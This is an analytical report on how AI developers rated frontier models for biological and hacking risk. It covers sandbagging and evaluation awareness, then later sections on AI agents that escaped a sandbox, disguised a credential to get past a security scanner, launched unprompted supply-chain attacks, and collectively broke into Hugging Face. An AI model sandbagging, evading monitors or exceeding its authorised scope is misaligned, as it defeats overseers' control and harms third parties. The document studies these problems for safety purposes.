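One of Opus 4's two virology scores was above the rule-in threshold, and the other was in the range where Anthropic wanted more evidence. Opus 4 beat the experts on the questions with images, but this did not help settle the rating because Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared, had beaten them too. On the 33 weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 18, although Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte spent three days questioning Opus 4. They thought it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

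Anthropic had no agreed way to combine these results into one answer. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and how far uplift on a written plan carries over to the real world. It was more confident in keeping Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 and in ruling out ASL-4 for Opus 4. It ruled out ASL-4 partly because an outside expert who tested Opus 4 for two days found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7 at helping with new weapons.

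### ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex

ChatGPT agent could search the web at length, operate a browser and run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product had reached its High threshold in biology, but treated it as High anyway. Its earlier models had already been "on the cusp", and it argued that a series of gains, each too small to matter alone, could carry a model over the threshold. This is a good reason not to judge a model only by comparing it with the last one.

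The test results were again mixed. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, chose ten very difficult biology questions that depended on extensive literature searches. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier o3 averaged 1.5. It did no better than o3 on 15 virology questions that o3 usually got wrong, and it scored below the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory protocols. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refused requests. They thought the real threat was a resourceful, persistent novice, although the model's mistakes could set back even somewhat experienced people by months.

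SecureBio also had an elicitation problem. During part of its testing, ChatGPT agent apparently changed and began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning, without the long chains of searches it had run before. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. Someone who saw only those scores might have concluded that the new product was less capable.

OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating in biology the following month. In its system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to cross the High threshold for hacking "in the near future". GPT-5.3-Codex, a later coding model, was the first it treated as High in that category.

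According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), past cyber incidents with severe harm had all required three skills: finding advanced flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to do damage at scale or avoid detection. OpenAI had a test for each skill, with an alarm level called a canary threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three thresholds. It matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on hacking puzzles and scored 90% to the predecessor's 87% on flaws in web applications. It improved most on simulated networks, where it completed 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A scenario counted as complete if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts.

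OpenAI wrote that reaching all three alarm levels was necessary for High but not sufficient. Its simulated networks had no active defenders and were tidier than real ones. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on a set of multi-stage attacks under more realistic constraints, and the model completed none of them. These findings don't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. But OpenAI had kept earlier models below High because they missed at least one alarm level, and it couldn't use that argument for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reached all three.

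OpenAI wrote in its later Frontier Governance Framework that it had treated models as crossing a threshold, even without direct evidence, when it was "unable to rule out that a new threshold had been reached". It gave this as an example of a safety margin but did not commit to doing the same for every future model. The framework leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment".

### What failed attempts can rule out

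Suppose that a developer gives a model 60 attempts at a dangerous task and it fails every time. (The figures are invented.) It is tempting to conclude that the model cannot do the task. But if the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

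*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 5% without making the result very surprising. If people then used the model for 10,000 real attempts, a rate of 5% would give them about 500 successes. For small values of *p*, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so each tenfold reduction in the bound takes about ten times as much testing:

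| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on success rate | Successes this allows in 10,000 real attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | about 2,600 |
| 60 | 4.9% | about 490 |
| 300 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | about 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | about 1 |

Anthropic's uplift trial belongs near the top of the table. Every participant made at least one critical error, but at most ten of them used Opus 4. Even if all ten results were independent, up to a quarter of similar people might produce a plan without such an error.

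The last column shows what a test cannot rule out, and it isn't a forecast. Someone with a sound written plan for a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, and 10,000 serious attempts are unlikely. The column is more realistic for hacking, because software can attack thousands of targets at very little cost.

### Models that recognise a test

The bound also assumes that a model performs as well in a test as it would for an attacker. This assumption fails if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and deliberately underperforms (sandbagging). Suppose the model in the example recognises half of its 60 attempts as tests and fails those on purpose. Only the other 30 attempts are then evidence of what the model can do, so the upper bound rises from 5% to about 10%. If the model recognises every attempt and fails on purpose, the developer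 sees the same 60 failures, but they give no upper bound.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic thinks a model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because a weaker result would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct it to underperform. Anthropic admits its ways of measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect.

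There is some direct evidence of sandbagging. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before release and found that it sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases the model's written reasoning referred to "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI partly addresses this by counting refusals as correct answers when it checks a model against a threshold. This accounts for open refusals but not for deliberate wrong answers, which still look like ignorance.

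Researchers know less about how much evaluation awareness changes results. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found internally that it influenced a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. The post mainly criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had reported "only modest behavioral effects". In its outside review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of the alignment assessment.

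These figures mostly come from tests for misbehaviour, so they don't apply directly to tests of weapons knowledge. They do reveal a gap in precautionary classification, which only helps when a score is high enough to raise doubt. If a model sandbags well, it gets a low score, and the developer rules out the higher tier without taking the precaution. To address this, Anthropic also uses evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring models in use.

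### The case for the rule and its costs

The best argument for precautionary classification is that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. If Anthropic puts ASL-3 safeguards on a model that does not need them, the model wrongly refuses some researchers. If Anthropic leaves them off a model that needs them, the model may help someone start an epidemic. The rule also lets a company act while experts are still arguing about the evidence. Ho and Berg did not think the existing tests were strong evidence that AI could help amateurs make biological weapons, but they found Anthropic's decision "largely justified" because the tests could not rule it out. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent High without waiting for definitive evidence.

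One drawback of these safeguards is that they hinder legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers would inevitably block some harmless requests, and it offered exemptions to vetted organisations. Harmless requests are harder to identify in hacking, because a security engineer looking for a flaw may type exactly what a criminal would. OpenAI said in *Cyber Safety* that it sends suspicious requests to a model that is less capable at hacking, and that it expected this to affect a "very small portion" of traffic. Customers who frequently use the riskier functions must verify their identity to keep access to them.

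A second drawback is that the level no longer describes what the model can do. High can mean that a model has the dangerous ability or that OpenAI could not rule it out. The two meanings are easy to confuse. On the day OpenAI published its careful wording about GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that this was its first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, as Fortune (2026) reported. A precautionary rating also tends to persist, because each new model is usually more capable than the one before. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology, like the rest of the GPT-5 series.

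The rule may also give a company less reason to find out whether its model has actually reached the level. A proper rule-in trial is slow and expensive, and the result may change very little if the model already has the safeguards. If the company skips the trial, the public loses information that would help other developers, some of which test much less. Two equally capable models can also end up at different levels because one company tested more thoroughly. Ho and Berg noted that nobody knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do in Anthropic's uplift trial, although they considered it broadly as capable as Opus 4.

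Finally, the rule offers no protection against a danger that has no level, such as the market crash, and its protection can be uneven even when a level exists. CBRN-3 covered four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic ran its own tests only for biological ones and relied on government bodies for the rest. Its new classifiers also covered only biological weapons at first, so the precaution was strongest in the area Anthropic already understood best.

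### A laboratory trial and Anthropic's 2026 ratings

Ho and Berg argued that doubts about written tests would probably remain until researchers ran trials in physical laboratories. One such trial appeared in February 2026. Its 153 novices worked either with AI models from mid-2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI made their first precautionary ratings, or without them. The researchers found no significant difference between the two groups on the main outcome.

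This is evidence that the models of that time did not transform what a beginner could do in a laboratory, and it makes it more likely that Opus 4 did not need ASL-3. It does not rule out a smaller effect. Suppose 5% of unaided novices succeed at a difficult task and a model doubles this to 10% (these figures are also invented). In two groups of about 76, roughly 4 people would succeed without the model and 8 with it. A gap that small could easily arise by chance, so a trial of this size would usually miss the doubling. Ho and Berg had also warned that laboratory trials can mislead in either direction, because researchers supply equipment that an attacker would have to find, but real attackers may have more time and determination.

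The trial also provides little evidence about later models or people with more training. Anthropic's 2026 policy sets separate thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and help with new ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic therefore did not move the model up as a precaution, despite finding a real increase in danger. The contents of the August risk report also list a change to the threshold for new weapons since the previous report, so readers comparing ratings over time have to check whether the threshold stayed the same.

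According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic retroactively raised its risk rating for known weapons, though to no higher than "low", after it disclosed a gap in its safeguard classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The rating measures the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, so it changed without any new finding about what the models could do. A developer can put a model in the right tier and still protect it less than the tier requires.

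## Rating hacking ability in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Precautionary classification only works if the policy has a higher tier, with defined requirements, to move a model into. In 2026, two companies ran short of tiers for hacking. In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and restricted it because of its hacking ability, although Anthropic's policy did not require this. In August, OpenAI had one tier left for GPT-6 Astra, but when it wrote that tier in 2025, it had not yet worked out which safeguards the tier would require.

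### How Mythos Preview became good at hacking

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic described a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. Hacking was among the most visible improvements. According to *Overview*, an outside summary of the card, Mythos Preview succeeded in 84% of attempts on a test of attacking the Firefox browser, compared with 15.2% for Opus 4.6, and solved every challenge in Cybench, a standard set of hacking exercises. *Section 3*, a companion summary, adds that with very little human steering, Mythos Preview could find zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker, and write working demonstrations of how to exploit them.

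The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model, sees such gains in hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. In AISI's view, developers are not explicitly training for it. This is plausible because the skills overlap so much. A programmer who fixes a flaw and an intruder who exploits it both have to work out where the program goes wrong, and both have to persist through many failed attempts.

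AISI also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level soon afterwards. This makes it unlikely that the ability came from a technique only Anthropic uses, but it is only indirect evidence about training, since both companies could have trained their models on hacking exercises. If AISI is right, a developer cannot prevent the ability by leaving hacking out of training, and should expect it to grow in any model that gets better at writing software.

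### A restriction that the policy did not require

Hacking was already one of the most common threat models in METR's comparison of company frameworks, and OpenAI had had levels for it since 2023. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against four threat models under version 3.0 of its policy, but according to *Overview*, it restricted access to the model because of its hacking ability, not because the policy required it. By this account, Anthropic had no binding formal threshold for hacking at the time.

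Anthropic gave only vetted partners access to the model, for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also monitored their use with classifiers for prohibited activity. In June it released a newer model in two forms. Anthropic said that Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked work in high-risk areas such as hacking and biology, while Claude Mythos 5 had the relevant safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. This arrangement puts customers, rather than models, into tiers, which makes sense for an ability that defenders need as much as attackers do.

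A company that acts outside its policy can move quickly, and it doesn't have to argue about whether a test score has reached a cut-off. But outsiders cannot tell what score would lead it to restrict the next model, or what evidence would persuade it to lift the restriction. The policy also doesn't oblige the company to do the same again when a competitor is about to release a similar model.

Some people doubted Anthropic's motives. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticised "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, defended Anthropic's decision to restrict the model's release. He compared it with OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI had only a general worry about what a text generator might do, while the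 worry about Mythos Preview was specifically that anyone with a credit card could have got attacks on every major browser and operating system.

Mowshowitz's claim about nearly all the world's software goes well beyond the Firefox results, which support a specific worry about one browser. Altman's criticism is harder to defend now, because his own company restricted its model's strongest hacking functions in September.

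### AISI's practice networks

Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people saw its model, so AISI's independent tests are useful. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* used two kinds of exercise. In the simpler kind, a model breaks into a single system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do the expert-level exercises before April 2025, and Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

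The harder kind is a cyber range, a practice network of many connected machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the result is weak evidence about whether it could attack a factory.

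These ranges are easier than most real targets because no defenders are watching the network and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. However, performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so 3 out of 10 is probably too low for these ranges.

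In May, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model), which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. That difference could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. A tier attached to a model's name may therefore cover versions that nobody had tested when the developer chose the tier.

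### Faster than the forecast

AISI also tracks how quickly hacking ability is growing. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had revised its estimate to every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

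If the horizon starts at *H* and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it is *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*). AISI put Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. Getting from there to eight hours means multiplying by 30, which is about 4.9 doublings:

| Estimate | Doubling time | Time to get from 16 minutes to 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 8 months | about 39 months |
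| February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 23 months |

By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was completing every task in the set that takes an expert more than eight hours. This comparison exaggerates the jump if other models were already ahead of Sonnet 4.5. The set has only six tasks that long, and few timings come from real experts. AISI couldn't say whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off. It also couldn't measure their time horizons precisely, because they failed almost none of the tasks.

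AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates were so high that it could not calculate a horizon. A safety margin based on the February trend would have been too small, even though the estimate was only a few months old and barely changed when AISI left out any single model.

### The evidence for rating Astra Critical

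OpenAI did have tiers for hacking ability, and it had written in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach the High tier. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February 2026 as a precaution, and it also rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, High. The only higher tier left for Astra was Critical, which is for models that can attack well-defended systems without human help.

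OpenAI reached that level in less than a month:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Paused internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Might be Critical | Kept its largest planned training run on hold, while smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | Still assessing | Restarted the large run |
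| 1 September | Critical | Announced limits on the strongest hacking functions |
| 3 September | Critical | Began the release |

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had reached its first conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. It published the more detailed evidence in *Path to Astra* and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

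Ordinary benchmarks were no longer much help. OpenAI had retired two of the tests it used for High because models had nearly mastered them. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks, but that score probably came partly from memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

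The strongest evidence came from tests on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, and allowed it to run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. They supervised it for safety but could not give it hints. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a widely used browser and could run commands on the host computer. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so they asked Astra to attack the official release. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a well-protected operating system in less than 12 hours.

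Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex, found a large improvement but did not see everything in the definition of Critical. The hardest set of tasks in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also completed 9 of 10 multi-stage attacks at least once. But Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven tasks in the top difficulty class.

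These results are compatible, because OpenAI gave Astra a lot of time and many assistants, and different testers may mean different things by "hardened". But the definition requires "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described success against only one browser and one operating system in its expert-led tests. The system card gives a numerical alarm level for each biological test but none for the hacking tests. OpenAI seems to have judged the evidence as a whole and leaned towards caution. That was reasonable, because spending another month looking for a third or fourth system would have had more effect on the model's label than on how dangerous it was.

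Deliberate underperformance is not much of a worry for this rating, because Astra did these things, but it is more of a worry for Astra's other ratings. OpenAI rated the model High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement because its scores fell short of the next alarm level in each area. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide the fact, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the faked wrong answers, but it caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI wrote of such behaviour that "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". These tests do not show that Astra underperforms unasked, because OpenAI had instructed it to do so.

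### The terms of release

OpenAI released Astra broadly but reserved advanced hacking work for a small group of testers. It planned to extend that access later to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a flaw under the standard safeguards, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised practice attacks on a customer's own systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. In a separate test of advanced hacking, much of which OpenAI wants to keep blocked, Daybreak Blue users got full answers to only 3.5% of requests.

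OpenAI had to guard against both misuse by customers and Astra hacking on its own initiative. To limit misuse, it trained the model to resist jailbreaks. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To catch unauthorised actions, OpenAI added a separate monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop the task. The monitor runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can happen before it intervenes.

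Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but in a product that another company has built on Astra, the task will stop.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt development

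In version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. It never announced that it had stopped all work on Astra. Whether it kept the promise depends mainly on when Astra became Critical under the framework and when OpenAI specified the safeguards.

The argument that OpenAI complied starts from 1 September, the day it announced the rating. By then it had stricter isolation for its test systems, encryption for saved copies of the model, monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, and a set of alignment tests that a new version must pass before staff can use it. OpenAI had promised to halt until it had specified safeguards, so if it had already specified them, it had no need to halt. It had even done more than the wording required, because it paused some of the work while it was still unsure of the rating.

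The case against OpenAI is that it did not treat Astra as it had treated earlier models. It had put ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex in the High tier because it could not rule out that they belonged there. On 7 August, it could not rule out Critical for Astra. If it had followed the same approach, the promise would have applied immediately, and OpenAI would have had to stop development altogether until the safeguards were specified. Instead it paused only the work that did not meet the new controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that some Astra training and testing met them by 18 August, while a "significant number" of other tasks were still waiting.

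The two-week pause in training is weaker evidence of compliance than it might appear. *Path to Astra* says that OpenAI paused this training after the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Astra was not involved. OpenAI would have needed to repair its research systems whatever Astra's level. It did hold back some larger runs for longer, until it had set stricter requirements for them.

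The favourable reading fits the promise's wording better, because OpenAI tied the promise to a model being Critical and did not mention doubtful cases. But that reading lets a company keep developing a model until it finishes the assessment, which is when it knows least about the danger. On the stricter reading, the period in dispute is fairly short. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, so it had specified at least some of the safeguards within eleven days. It has not said when it considered the full set specified, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

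### The simulated attacks reported in September

AISI instead tested whether Astra would attack systems that nobody had asked it to attack. It gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated, with other language models writing the replies, so Astra could not reach any real system. In some runs, Astra tried to win through a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It invented identities and first made honest contributions to a project so that the developers would trust it.

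OpenAI knew of these attacks when it released Astra and reported them in the system card. AISI had seen them in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. When the instructions prohibited internet access, Astra attacked in only 2 of 500 runs. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but people who set real tasks often don't prohibit actions they haven't thought of.

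OpenAI's own test suggests the opposite. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident and planted a tempting target nearby, to see whether a model would attack it instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the target in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. Astra may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble that incident. OpenAI revised the card on 9 September to explain how the test related to Astra's training, and added that an absence of failures in its tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* makes a similar objection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on the day of release, said that Astra was better at staying within its authorised scope, but it did not mention AISI's result.

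Astra may attack only when it correctly identifies its environment as simulated, which would make AISI's result much less worrying. It often considered whether the exercise was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. AISI was still investigating this explanation when OpenAI published the card, and pointed out that models in earlier incidents had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated.

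On 28 July, AISI discovered that agents in one of its hacking exercises had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. It found such actions in 10 of the exercise's 122 runs, which used several models. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, and noted that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet.

AISI's finding did not change Astra's rating. OpenAI had the result by the day of release, but Astra was already at OpenAI's highest level for hacking. That level also measures what a model can do, while AISI's finding was about what Astra does unasked. The framework deals with such behaviour mainly through safeguards, so the finding mattered more for the terms of release than for the rating. The system card's change log, which runs to 29 September, shows no later change to the rating or the terms. Its last entry adds an appendix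 on "dots", a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

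## Behaviour found after testing in OpenAI's July 2026 incidents

AISI's finding about Astra concerned propensity, which OpenAI's risk levels mostly leave out. Two incidents that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, before it rated Astra, had raised the same problem. In the first, a model got through its pre-deployment tests and then acted outside its instructions while OpenAI staff were using it. In the second, models taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI knew that its models were good at hacking but did not expect them to attack another company without being asked.

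### A model that kept trying

In spring 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing problem in geometry. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let some staff use it under monitoring. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes what went wrong.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack. The contest's instructions were to submit work on GitHub, a public code site, and the model followed those instead. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated computer that should have prevented this, but it spent an hour finding a way out. Earlier models had stopped trying to submit when they met the same barrier.

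The model's submission did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo its effects. The model had found a better training method, and other contestants saw it before OpenAI withdrew the submission. Six later record-breaking entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The other case looks worse. The model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised a credential so that the scanner would not detect it. It wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting round the scanner.

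OpenAI's tests missed this behaviour partly because OpenAI had built them for models that work for shorter periods. A ten-minute test cannot show what a model does after being stuck for an hour, even if the test is run a thousand times. In the earlier example of 60 failed attempts, more testing slowly lowered the upper bound on the model's success rate. Repeating a ten-minute test lowers the upper bound only for behaviour in the first ten minutes.

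A longer session is more likely to include a forbidden action, even if the risk is the same at every step. Suppose a hypothetical model takes a forbidden action once in every 5,000 actions, on average. A developer who runs 100 tests of 20 actions each has a 67% chance of seeing none, but a single working session of 5,000 actions has a 63% chance of including at least one. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, so the real risk per action probably rises.

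The controls had a similar weakness because most of them checked one action at a time and blocked it, allowed it or asked the user. A long-running model can take a series of steps that each look acceptable but together produce a result that nobody would have approved.

### Tests built from incidents

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and it added a monitor that reads the whole session and can pause it until the user has looked at it. It also made the model's actions easier for users to inspect. Then it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access, and by 20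 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks.

OpenAI gave no figures for the replay, and its idea of low severity is debatable. In one case it considered low severity, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user and tried to log in to those of other employees, for no good reason. In another, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The outcomes were minor, but a failed attempt is as much evidence of what the model tends to do as a successful one.

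Tests built from incidents have the advantage of starting from something a model did during real work. They should also be harder for a model to recognise as tests than invented puzzles are. OpenAI reported that when a model improved on these tests, it also behaved more safely in use, and few safety tests have that kind of evidence.

Tests built from past incidents cover only the kinds of misbehaviour already seen. If a developer also trains on similar situations, a good score may show only that the model has learned to behave well in those situations, as may have happened with Astra. The developer could reduce this problem by keeping some incidents out of training and using them only for tests. Somebody would still have to notice each new kind of misbehaviour first, so the method works best when early use is limited and closely watched, as it was here.

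### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published this account, its security team linked its own agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size, also took part.

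OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work without internet access or contact with one another. But agents set up a message board on 8 July and reached the internet, and on 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its internal messaging system. No human had directed them to do this.

The best outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that roughly 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's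 models. It used AI agents for much of the reading and said they were often unreliable, so the details are less certain than the overall picture.

The two organisations gave different reasons for the break-in. In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had broken in to get the solutions. METR concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Many already had the flag, because they had worked out how the benchmark generated it. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way.

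METR's explanation fits the evidence better, since agents that already had the answer had little reason to steal it. OpenAI's August account is largely consistent with this, although it still lists looking up solutions as a main cause. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make the check the agents anticipated, so breaking into a company did not raise their score.

Impossible tasks made matters much worse, and the agents rarely gave up on them. METR found that agents on the board had often received a task with no intended solution. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

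Agents under the same test conditions also behaved differently. Some read the board, reasoned that the activity was clearly unethical, and left. Another held back because the attack was outside its task, until a different agent wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. A test of one agent working alone would not have shown how it responded to pressure from another agent.

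### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's reviewers later read through old training records and found that probing of the surrounding systems and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common during a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1. Training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI therefore had several chances to notice the growing propensity and could have measured it, but nobody was looking for it at the time.

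Staff did see some of the later signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the alert in June, and OpenAI's August account gives the rest:

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its significance |
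| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue |
| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed | Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the board, and evaluations resumed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in | Hugging Face had already detected and stopped it |
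| 19–20 July | An alert reported unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the evaluation and traced the break-in to its agents |

The victim noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 27 June, OpenAI had an alert, staff to read it and the correct explanation of its cause, but no rule requiring them to stop the run. OpenAI has since written a rule that staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

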